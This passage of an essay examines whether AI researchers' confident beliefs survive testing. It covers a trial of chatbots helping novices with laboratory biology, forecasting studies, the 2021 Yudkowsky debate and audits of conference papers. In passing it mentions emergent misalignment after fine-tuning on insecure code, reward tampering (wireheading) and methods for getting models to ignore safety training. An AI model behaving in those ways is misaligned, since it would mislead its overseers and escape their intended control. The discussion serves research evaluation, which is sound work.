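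Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without help. But the main result can't establish that they overestimated how much a chatbot would multiply a novice's chances, because their predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a factor of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Measures that more people could reach mostly favoured the chatbot group.

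| Task | Succeeded with chatbots | Succeeded without |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the chatbot group succeeded more often (P = 0.059) and about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates widened to 80% in the chatbot group against 63% in the other group (P = 0.025). With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one P value below 0.05 is not very surprising, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

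Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that, at 21 of them, more people in the chatbot group than in the comparison group reached the step. The steps within a task come in sequence, so someone who gets an early start is counted again at each later step. The 22 comparisons therefore carry much less information than 22 separate tests would.

The researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The model also assumes that the tasks have something in common, so that help with growing cells counts as some evidence of help with the harder tasks. A modest benefit is most likely, but there may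 be none.

The virologists' forecasts look more accurate by this measure. The virologists greatly overestimated novices' chances both with and without chatbots, but their median forecasts were 30% without chatbots and 40% with them, an improvement of a third, which is close to the model's estimate. The superforecasters' median forecast with chatbots was double their median without them.

### The gap between written and practical tasks

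In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a large benefit on tasks done entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

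The UK AI Security Institute had similarly found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions), compared with people using the internet alone.

Active Site's trial also offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were among the leading models in Zhang and colleagues' study, so different models don't explain much of the contrast in results. If chatbots had also multiplied the odds of completing the trial's core tasks by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people in the chatbot group would have finished them, instead of four. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it is strong evidence that an advantage of this size on written problems did not carry over to laboratory work.

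Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because videos can show people how to move their hands. But the team had also expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and it turned out to be the easiest core task. More than half of the novices managed it without a chatbot.

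Part of the problem was bad advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the chatbot group's conversations and notebooks. They focused on a planning step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen the right materials, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the manual part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

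Participants who planned correctly may also have been better at the bench, so correcting everyone else's plans would not necessarily have given them a 41% chance. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial showed manual skill to be a barrier, because many participants had already made mistakes at the computer, on the kind of work where models score highly.

A benchmark question comes with the relevant facts and a precise request, usually written by an expert, but a novice in the laboratory has to notice what is wrong, decide what to ask and judge the reply. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this difficulty even on a written molecular biology test, where the best model scored 49% alone and novices with access to models scored 25%. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, although a model could have examined a photograph of an experiment. But more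 use might not have helped, since heavy users were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the chatbot group came to think chatbots helped them less, while the internet-only group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

Other bench studies don't resolve the disagreement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure. Three of the five with a chatbot finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time, and staff helped participants who got stuck. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*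 quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying its internal studies found that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". That is compatible with Active Site's result, since four people with chatbots succeeded there. Measuring the benefit also requires knowing how many would have succeeded without a model.

### Help for people who already have training

Novices may be the wrong people to study when judging the risk of an attack. Someone with partial training can ask precise questions and spot a wrong answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. People like this would probably benefit from a new model before complete beginners do, so a trial with novices could reveal the risk late. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. But there are far more people without training, and even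 a small rise in what they can do might add many potential attackers.

Both groups are worth studying, but experts are harder to study. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, points out that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Experts also differ greatly in skill, which makes comparisons between groups noisy. One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with a chatbot and one without, and to vary the order. Active Site's finding that chatbots gave novices little benefit in 2025 doesn't imply that they would give trained biologists little benefit.

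### Cost, delay and newer models

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. That is expensive for one null result but not for this field. The METR article estimates that the virology test on which o3 beat the experts cost $0.4 million, and that LAB-Bench, another written biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

According to the same article, the trial should have happened earlier, and the main obstacle was finding capable staff, not money. Four people worked full-time for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and run the laboratory for eight weeks. That is too slow for commercial releases, because a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author therefore proposes regular trials, perhaps twice a year, to check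 whether the quicker written tests still predict anything about practical work.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so the result applies to chatbots that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. This suggests that a new trial could find a larger benefit, although novices would still have to get the better advice and be able to use it.

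Current models also have weaknesses in practical judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, partly because tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that working scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

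After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with chatbots would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. A trial of the same size would be too small to distinguish either figure from the 6.6% who finished without chatbots. An 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate would require about 280 people in each group. A repeat would be more informative if it used easier tasks or if its main outcome counted partial progress.

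## How well researchers predict results, and whether predictable experiments are worth running

Forecasters expected AI to help more than it did in both the programming trial and the biology trial. But each trial had one main result, and most forecasters could have been wrong because of a single mistaken assumption. Measuring how often researchers are right requires predictions about many experiments.

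### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked forecasters which had done better. The forecasters read a summary of each method, without results. The winner was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them.

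The team recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. Most had published on their topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. The team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to earlier papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%).

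With only 45 pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, from 35% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 77% for the model. The experts may have had some skill, but probably not enough to be right three times in four. If the experts and the model were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, a gap of at least seven pairs would still appear about one time in six. The full test set of 1,585 pairs gives much stronger evidence of the model's skill, since the model was right on 77% of them. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset, so the experts might also have done better on ordinary pairs.

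Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but some of that agreement is automatic because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people each tossed a coin, the majority would contain three of them in 20 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, four in 10 and all five in 2, so on average they would agree with their majority 68.75% of the time. The experts' figure is higher than chance would easily explain, so they shared some opinions, but those opinions didn't predict the winners.

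Wen and colleagues also give a ceiling for human performance, the 60.0% accuracy of the best expert on each topic. They chose the best experts by their scores on these same pairs, which favours lucky guessers. With nine pairs per topic, the average in this study, the best of five people guessing at random would get about 69% right. The experts' answers were somewhat alike, which lowers the best score that luck alone would produce, but 60% is still no evidence that any expert was better at predicting results than the others.

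### What close contests leave out

Both methods in each pair were good enough to appear in a paper, and the scoring ignored the size of the win, so a method that led by a tenth of a point on two of three benchmarks still counted as the winner. Wen and colleagues also asked for a choice, not a probability. The results therefore don't mean that half of what researchers confidently believe is wrong.

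A researcher might be unable to predict which of two published methods will perform better and still be right about nearly everything they believe with 95% confidence. For example, almost any researcher would be very confident that a network trained on correct labels will classify new images better than one trained on shuffled labels. A benchmark built from published comparisons doesn't include such pairs, because few people would publish them.

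Researchers are well calibrated at 95% confidence if about 95% of the beliefs they hold with that confidence are true. Measuring this would require collecting such beliefs, without favouring those that seem doubtful, and testing them all. If only 85% were true, about 50 tests would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. A list of famous refutations can't replace this sample, since people remember refutations because they were surprising.

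### Predicting scores instead of winners

Two studies from 2026 asked AI models, rather than people, for numerical predictions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. In one part, which covered 1,173 experiments, a model read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same project, and predicted the new score.

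Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction error by the typical change from one experiment to the next in that project. Predicting that each experiment would repeat the project's last score gave an average error of 0.61. To find out how much of this was noise, they reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. Even a forecaster who knew the true average for every experiment would have had an error of at least 0.21. At least a third of the 0.61 therefore comes from chance, which no theory of machine learning could remove. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21.

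The same noise can mislead researchers when they interpret results. In the main part of *TasteVal*, models and 24 human experts directed experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent carried out the experiments. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much the score varied between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

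Models could find good solutions without checking carefully for noise. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, scoring on these tasks was quick and had little noise, so checking for noise was less valuable than it would be in most research.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five models on changes to programs for eight old Kaggle competitions. AI models proposed the changes, half intended to raise the score and half to lower it. Each tested model saw the code before and after a change and predicted the new score. The analysis covers 269 changes.

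| Model | Direction right | R² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another explains. Even the best model left half of the variation unexplained, though its R² ranged from 0.39 on one task to 0.94 on another.

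Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large changes. When a change moved the score by two units, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But any forecaster with incomplete information will do this, since some of the largest changes are large because of things nobody could have foreseen. Someone deciding which experiment to run has only the prediction and wants to know how large a change to expect. The last column, which is R² divided by the fourth column, shows this. By this measure, all five models exaggerated. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one unit, the actual gain averaged about 0.8.

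The models predicted the direction of a change correctly more often than Wen and colleagues' experts picked a winner, but the tasks differ too much to compare fairly. Half of the changes in the Kaggle study were meant to make results worse, and the forecasters could read the code. Every model was also more accurate when Bansal and colleagues left out the changes with the smallest effects, so a forecaster's accuracy depends heavily on how much the outcomes differ.

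### Agreement about proposals

Some tests of research judgement don't use experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that *TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark by Baig and colleagues, scores models against what experts prefer rather than how the research turned out.

The experts in Wen and colleagues' study agreed somewhat, but their majority vote was right on fewer than half of the pairs. Experts may be better at judging other kinds of research than such close comparisons. Still, a model could get a perfect score on *TASTE* by copying wrong opinions.

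Expert preference may be the only way to judge a proposal that would take years to carry out, or one that is valuable because it raises a good question. When a proposal makes a testable prediction, waiting for the result is a better check.

### Why results seem obvious afterwards

Researchers rarely write down what they expect, so most claims that a result was predictable come from people who already know it. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed this in a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War. He listed six statements as findings, each with a reason to expect it, although the study had found the opposite of each. One was that better-educated men showed more psychological symptoms, because intellectuals are less stable than the man in the street. Another was that Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the Pacific islands,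 because they were used to it. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone would spend so much money to establish such obvious things, and then told readers that the statements were false.

Lazarsfeld then revealed that every statement on the list was the opposite of what the study had found. Poorly educated soldiers had shown more symptoms than well educated ones, and Southerners had coped no better with the heat than Northerners. He argued that readers would have called the real findings obvious too if he had given those first. The list was a trick on readers rather than an experiment, and he didn't measure how many believed it.

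Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in a 1975 paper titled *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He had people read about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. He told one group nothing about the ending, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred. Everyone then estimated from the description how likely each outcome had been. People who hadn't been told the ending gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while those told that the British had won gave it more than half. The other outcomes also seemed more likely to the people who thought they had occurred. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked readers to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but this made little difference.

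Paul Slovic and Fischhoff applied the idea to science in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). Their participants read about experiments with two possible results. One group estimated how likely each result would be to recur if it came up on the first trial. The other group learned which result had come up, and was more confident that it would recur. Hindsight can therefore make a replication look as unnecessary as the original experiment, because a result that seems inevitable also seems certain to happen again.

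Asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Recording a prediction before the experiment protects against it better. Mixing real and invented results in the emergent misalignment survey served a similar purpose.

### The 2021 dispute

Some researchers argue instead that experiments with predictable results were unnecessary. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered questions in an online chat about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The transcript appeared on the discussion site LessWrong as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021).

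Yudkowsky said that almost all research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, would be no use for superintelligent systems. He said it also did not "teach me anything I could not have said in advance" of the paper. He partly blamed incentives, since people like projects they know will succeed and lead to a publication.

One commenter on the discussion pointed to a 2018 blog post that described a simple version of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward, and solved it in about a sentence. DeepMind later ran an experiment that, in this commenter's view, mostly confirmed what the post had said. Another commenter had heard about the plans of Ought, an organization that studied whether people could solve a hard problem by dividing it among many helpers who each saw only a small part. This commenter had been highly confident that the approach would fail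 unless there was an obvious way to divide the problem, and had since heard that it did fail. Neither commenter thought the experiment they described was worthless, and the second thought Ought's was worth running for the small chance of a valuable surprise.

A third commenter estimated that over 80% of the work in published papers, at least at one Berkeley research centre, had results that the author could have predicted once they had the idea. Rohin Shah, who had worked at the centre and wrote a newsletter about alignment research, replied that this did not match his experience at all. Among his own AI papers, he found only two where he could have predicted at the start how the first algorithm he tried would perform. One was meant to communicate an idea, and the other reported results he had intended as baselines. The third commenter then withdrew the estimate.

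Shah also suggested why other people's results look predictable. A reader knows that a paper's method probably worked, because otherwise there would usually be no paper. The reader also learns from the introduction what to expect, since the authors write it after seeing the results. Shah called this explanation cynical and said he did not know whether it was true.

### Whether the results were predictable

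The examples that support Yudkowsky are weak evidence, because people picked them from memory after the results were known. The commenter on Ought may well have made the prediction with the stated confidence, but a list of remembered successes leaves out equally confident predictions that failed and experiments whose results the person would have called obvious either way. Shah's count has less of this problem because it covers a whole set of papers, but it also relies on memory and is limited to one researcher's work.

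A hypothetical example supports Shah's point about papers. Suppose 30% of new ideas work, and researchers publish 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 ideas, 27 successes and 7 failures become papers. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and always predicts success would be correct for about 79% of the papers but only 30% of the ideas. People who judge the field's predictability by its papers would therefore greatly overestimate how well they could have predicted its experiments.

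Wen and colleagues' test removed most of these clues. The summaries left out results and dates and described both methods in the same format, so experts couldn't simply pick the method the paper was written to promote. The experts' majority vote was no better than chance, as one would expect from Shah's explanation. However, the methods in each pair were closely matched, and the experts did not claim to have a deep theory of AI.

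The fine-tuned model was right on 77% of the full set, so many of these results were predictable from earlier work, even if experts with nine minutes per pair couldn't predict them. This gives some support to the idea that a better forecaster would find many experiments unsurprising. But the model learned from the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, so its success is not much of a reason to run fewer experiments.

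One of Shah's stories shows how easily people can explain a result that is wrong. While presenting a project, he mentioned some results he had not expected. Many people in the room came up with reasons to expect them, and he was fairly sure that some called them unsurprising. He remained unconvinced, and later found that a mathematical result his method relied on gave very noisy estimates in this setting. After he fixed this, the results matched his original expectations.

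### Explanations and forecasts

If a theory makes results predictable, people who have the theory should forecast better than people who don't. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with language models in *Predictive Credit*. One model explained how a planned change to an experiment would affect the result. A forecaster model then predicted the result twice, once from the plan alone and once with the explanation added. The study covered 336 cases in three settings.

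The explanations did not reliably improve the forecasts. In 72 cases that involved predicting whether chemicals are toxic, the average error was 0.0206 without an explanation and 0.0204 with one. But when the forecaster made the same prediction twice, its two answers were 64.5% closer together with the explanation. A second forecaster that received the same explanations also became more consistent, but its error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

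To check that these null results didn't come from forecasters ignoring what they read, Ning and colleagues wrote an explanation of a mechanism they knew was at work, and it reduced the error by 2.6 percentage points. So a correct explanation can help, but a merely plausible one may only make a forecaster settle on an answer. People might use explanations better than these models did. Still, a researcher who says that a theory predicted a result could be asked to show that forecasts made with the theory are more accurate than forecasts made from the plan alone.

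### What a confirmed prediction adds

Even if Yudkowsky could predict most results, the experiments might still be worth running, because a successful prediction should raise confidence in the theory behind it. In the LessWrong thread, Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, attributed this argument to a typical alignment researcher so that he could answer it. He imagined Yudkowsky replying that he was already more than confident enough after years of testing his intuitions against experience, and did not need to feign uncertainty.

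Confirming a prediction supports a theory more when the result would be less likely if the theory were false. Suppose a researcher is 95% confident in a theory that gives a result a 98% probability. If the result would have a 90% probability were the theory false, seeing it raises the researcher's confidence only to 95.4%. If that probability is 20% instead, confidence rises to 98.9%.

A failed prediction has a much larger effect, cutting the researcher's confidence from 95% to 32% in the second example. By the researcher's own figures, the chance of this is about 6%, so the experiment will probably change that confidence only a little but might change it a lot. Bensinger's imagined reply is therefore reasonable when every serious rival theory predicts the same result. Faster training with batch normalization was weak evidence for the internal covariate shift explanation because rival theories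 also predicted it. When rival theories disagree about the result, the reply is reasonable only if the researcher's confidence is deserved, and past confidence can't establish that without a record of predictions.

The commenter who had withdrawn the 80% estimate made the same point more politely, wondering how well calibrated MIRI's intuitive judgements were. A fair test would need experiments not chosen for being easy to predict, forecasts with probabilities, and other researchers' forecasts for comparison. Beating chance would not be enough, since a simple rule might do that too.

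This commenter also proposed explaining the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of field. In some fields, plausible ideas are easy to come up with but mostly wrong, so researchers need experiments to discover which ones hold. In others, a good theory predicts many facts in advance, and experiments mainly serve to convince everyone else. The commenter suspected that MIRI saw AI more as the second kind than most machine learning researchers did.

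An experiment can be worth running just to convince other people. A researcher who correctly predicts a result learns little from it, but colleagues who expected something different can learn a lot, and they cannot inspect the researcher's intuitions. The experiment is most likely to persuade them if they state their predictions beforehand. Otherwise, hindsight may lead them to think they had agreed all along.

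### Predictable or irrelevant

Jacob Steinhardt, Lipton's co-author on the essay about scholarship in machine learning, offered a counterexample in the thread: whether larger models do better or worse on data unlike their training data. He wrote that researchers would have bet on both sides, and that he had wrongly expected larger models to do worse. The result also raised his estimate of how well networks generalize.

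Yudkowsky did not claim that he could have predicted this. He replied that he would have learned nothing about the central difficulty of alignment from either answer, and that he looked for experiments from which he could learn "something relevant that I don't know". Bensinger likewise expected him to dismiss many experiments whose results he couldn't predict, because he would think the findings didn't apply to AGI.

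A separate objection is that results from today's systems may not hold for a system that nobody has built. Forecasting contests can't settle this, because they only test whether someone can predict the results of experiments on today's systems. Steinhardt thought AGI would resemble current systems in many ways and differ from them in many others. Bensinger said MIRI saw it as "a weird specific sort of AI" rather than an extension of current systems. Someone who holds MIRI's view can learn little from most current experiments, even when the results are surprising.

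Yudkowsky made exceptions, including for a project at Redwood Research, a safety organization, to train a model to avoid violence in the text it wrote. The project interested him because researchers could test the trained model on unfamiliar cases and find out what it had actually learned. Shah suspected that people found the project unusually hard to predict only because they were considering it before its paper came out.

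## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Batch normalization was one obvious belief that failed a direct test. The table compares the seven that followed it.

| Belief | Evidence that researchers held it | Test | Result | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW | Claims in many papers, though few developers switched | Tune eleven optimizers with equal care | Speedups of at most 1.4, falling to about 1.1 in the largest models | Scaling the settings differently kept the speedup near 1.4 |
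| Years of reuse have spoiled test-set rankings | Warnings written before the test | Score existing models on new images | Accuracy fell, but the ranking hardly changed | A correction cut the average ImageNet drop from 11.7 to 3.6 points |
| Reasoning training works because the rewards mark right answers | The researchers' own account, written afterwards | Reward answers at random | One Qwen model gained 21.4 points | A better prompt gave most of that gain without training |
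| Sparse autoencoders recover a network's concepts, and single neurons don't | A 2023 article that treated the point about neurons as settled | Train autoencoders on random networks and compare them with simple probes | Label scores overlapped, and probes did as well or better | Other measures separated trained from random networks, and the readability of neurons is in dispute |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow task changes little else | A small survey before publication | Train GPT-4o to write insecure code | 20% of answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned | Other groups replicated the effect, but its size varies greatly |
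| AI tools speed up experienced programmers | Recorded forecasts of 38 to 39% less time | Randomized trial with 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer | A second trial pointed to a speedup, but many developers refused to work without AI |
| Chatbots help novices do laboratory biology | Recorded forecasts of a rise from 12% to 27% finishing | Randomized trial with 153 novices | 5.2% finished with chatbots and 6.6% without | A reanalysis blamed many failures on poor planning |

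### How well the beliefs are documented

Only the last three rows use expectations that people stated before the result was public. Of these, the survey about fine-tuning is weaker evidence than the two sets of numerical forecasts.

For the other four beliefs, the evidence is mostly what researchers wrote in papers, which shows that a claim was common but not how confident anyone was. Their behavior sometimes suggests that they had doubts. Few developers dropped AdamW, and researchers who warned about reused test sets kept using those sets to rank their models. The evidence is weakest for random rewards because it dates from after the results. In these four cases, it is safer to say that researchers acted as if the belief didn't need testing than that most of them would have bet heavily on it.

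Time and money may partly explain the difference. Researchers running a months-long trial with paid participants can add a round of forecasts for little extra money. When a training run takes only a day, most people wouldn't think to ask their colleagues for predictions before it ends. But the fine-tuning experiment was also fairly cheap, and it still included a survey.

### Causes of the errors

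In the random-reward and sparse autoencoder cases, researchers had not run a control. They could at any time have replaced the answer checker with a coin flip in the first case, or the trained network with a random one in the second.

The optimizer papers had a comparison, but it was unequal. The random-reward comparison was also unequal, because the untrained model had to answer in a format that lowered its score, and this made the result look more dramatic than it was.

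Before the two trials with people, researchers had treated proxies as direct measures. They used scores on written biology questions to judge laboratory skill, and counts of merged code or programmers' own impressions to judge time saved. Autoencoder label scores are another example of this problem, as well as of missing controls.

Several groups also assumed that results from one setting would hold in others. Methods that worked on Qwen models failed on Llama, and a large speedup on a simple web server was little evidence of how work would go on a million lines of familiar code. People who correct a belief can make the same mistake, for example by applying METR's 19% slowdown to programmers in general or to later tools.

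Test-set reuse doesn't fit this scheme well, because the belief came from a worst-case theorem, not a faulty experiment. Emergent misalignment fits even less well, because developers hadn't thought to test whether training on code affects a model's opinion of humans. A checklist of controls and baselines would have caught most of the other errors, but it would not have led developers to that question.

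These cases can't show which cause is most common, because an error that one extra training run can expose is much more likely to be found than one that requires a $1.9 million trial.

### What a list of surprises leaves out

All seven cases attracted attention because their results surprised someone, so the collection may make the field look worse than it is.

Suppose researchers in one field test 400 obvious beliefs and find that 2% are false. In a second field, researchers test 16 and find that half are false. Each field now has eight refutations. If nobody publishes the confirmations, the two records look the same, although an obvious belief is 25 times as likely to be false in the second field. Adding more refutations doesn't help, because they don't show how many beliefs were confirmed.

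Selection also exaggerates individual results, as picking the best of many noisy training runs does, so some of the shrinkage in the table's last column would be expected even if every original experiment had been sound.

The objection is weaker where researchers reported on a whole set of claims. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 transformer modifications and published all 19 results, so their two clear successes give a success rate for that set. Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting in more than a hundred competitions instead of picking one that had gone wrong. A single case is also enough to refute a claim that something never happens. But the list can't support a statement such as "most of what the field considers obvious is false".

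To estimate that share, researchers could draw recent papers at random, extract the claims each paper relies on without testing, and ask a panel how confident they are in each one. They would then draw 50 at random from the claims the panel considers nearly certain, decide in advance what result would count against each, and publish every outcome. If six failed, the estimate would be 12%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 24%. Some claims would probably be too expensive to test, and leaving them out could bias the estimate again. If the researchers could test only 40 and six failed, anywhere from six to 16 of the 50 could be false.

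Nobody seems to have done this for beliefs, but several groups have used AI agents to do something similar for papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 experimental papers at random from NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. Their tool compared each paper with its code and reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. For 8% of the papers, the tool found code that produced every result it traced. Most discrepancies were missing code or differences between the method described and the one programmed, neither of which proves that a paper's conclusion is false.

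Rerunning the experiments is more direct, but a failure is hard to interpret. In *RECLAIM* (2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues had four AI agents each try to reproduce one central result per paper from 100 NeurIPS papers. The best agent succeeded with 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent carried out the method faithfully and still missed the published number. They can't tell whether the agent made a mistake in these attempts or the result varies with the seed and hardware, and they had no human reproductions for comparison. They also cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original authors' code.

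The lowest figures come from SAI, a company that used agents to check all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026, another leading conference. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers, or about 8%. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, also gives eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, or about 9%. But missing files and broken software counted as failures, and four papers depended on models that had since gone offline.

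All these audits test whether a paper's own results hold up. A paper can pass and still share the field's mistaken assumptions. For example, Santurkar and colleagues confirmed that batch normalization speeds up training, but the accepted explanation for it failed their test.

### Why obvious beliefs go untested

A well-calibrated researcher who is 95% sure of a belief should expect a test to confirm it 19 times out of 20, and confirmations are hard to publish. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, an announcement about reproduction studies, explains that the field mainly rewards novelty, and such studies don't introduce new designs or beat the best scores. The more obvious a belief is, the less a researcher can expect to gain from testing it, even if the field would benefit from the answer.

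Researchers who try to refute the belief face other problems. Schaeffer and colleagues write that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticized work, so they see little value in the critique. Occasionally a reviewer has ties to that work and opposes the critique. Junior researchers who can't reproduce a result from a famous laboratory may face unfair criticism and start to doubt themselves. In a small field, the people they criticize may also review their next paper or consider them for a job.

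Published errors can therefore last a long time. For example, the paper on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal because there is little research on what happens to critiques. The seven cases can't fill that gap because they could include only published refutations. Several of these were highly visible, and one appeared in *Nature*.

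### The proposal for a refutations track

In a paper for NeurIPS's 2025 position paper track, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the main machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with peer review and the same prestige as other tracks. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, as journals do with corrections. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, addresses a central claim, helps improve the record, and concerns influential work. The criticized authors would have a chance to respond.

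They chose the name because a result can be reproducible while the conclusion drawn from it is misleading. Their example is model collapse, the prediction that generative models will quickly deteriorate as they learn from the output of earlier models. Some experiments found this when each new model trained only on its predecessor's output. In later experiments that mixed real and generated data, models deteriorated little or not at all. Rerunning the first experiments would only have confirmed their numbers. (Some of the proposal's authors also worked on the later experiments, so they have a personal interest in how conferences treat such work.)

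One objection is that conferences already accept good critiques. The noise experiment on batch normalization appeared in a main conference track, and a 2021 critique of progress in reinforcement learning won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques are harder to get through review and need different rules. For example, anonymous review may be impossible when the evidence includes a public exchange with the original authors. They add that NeurIPS created a separate datasets and benchmarks track for similar reasons.

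Critics might also worry that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The review criteria are supposed to keep these out, but applying them well requires enough careful reviewers, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves argue that conferences have too few.

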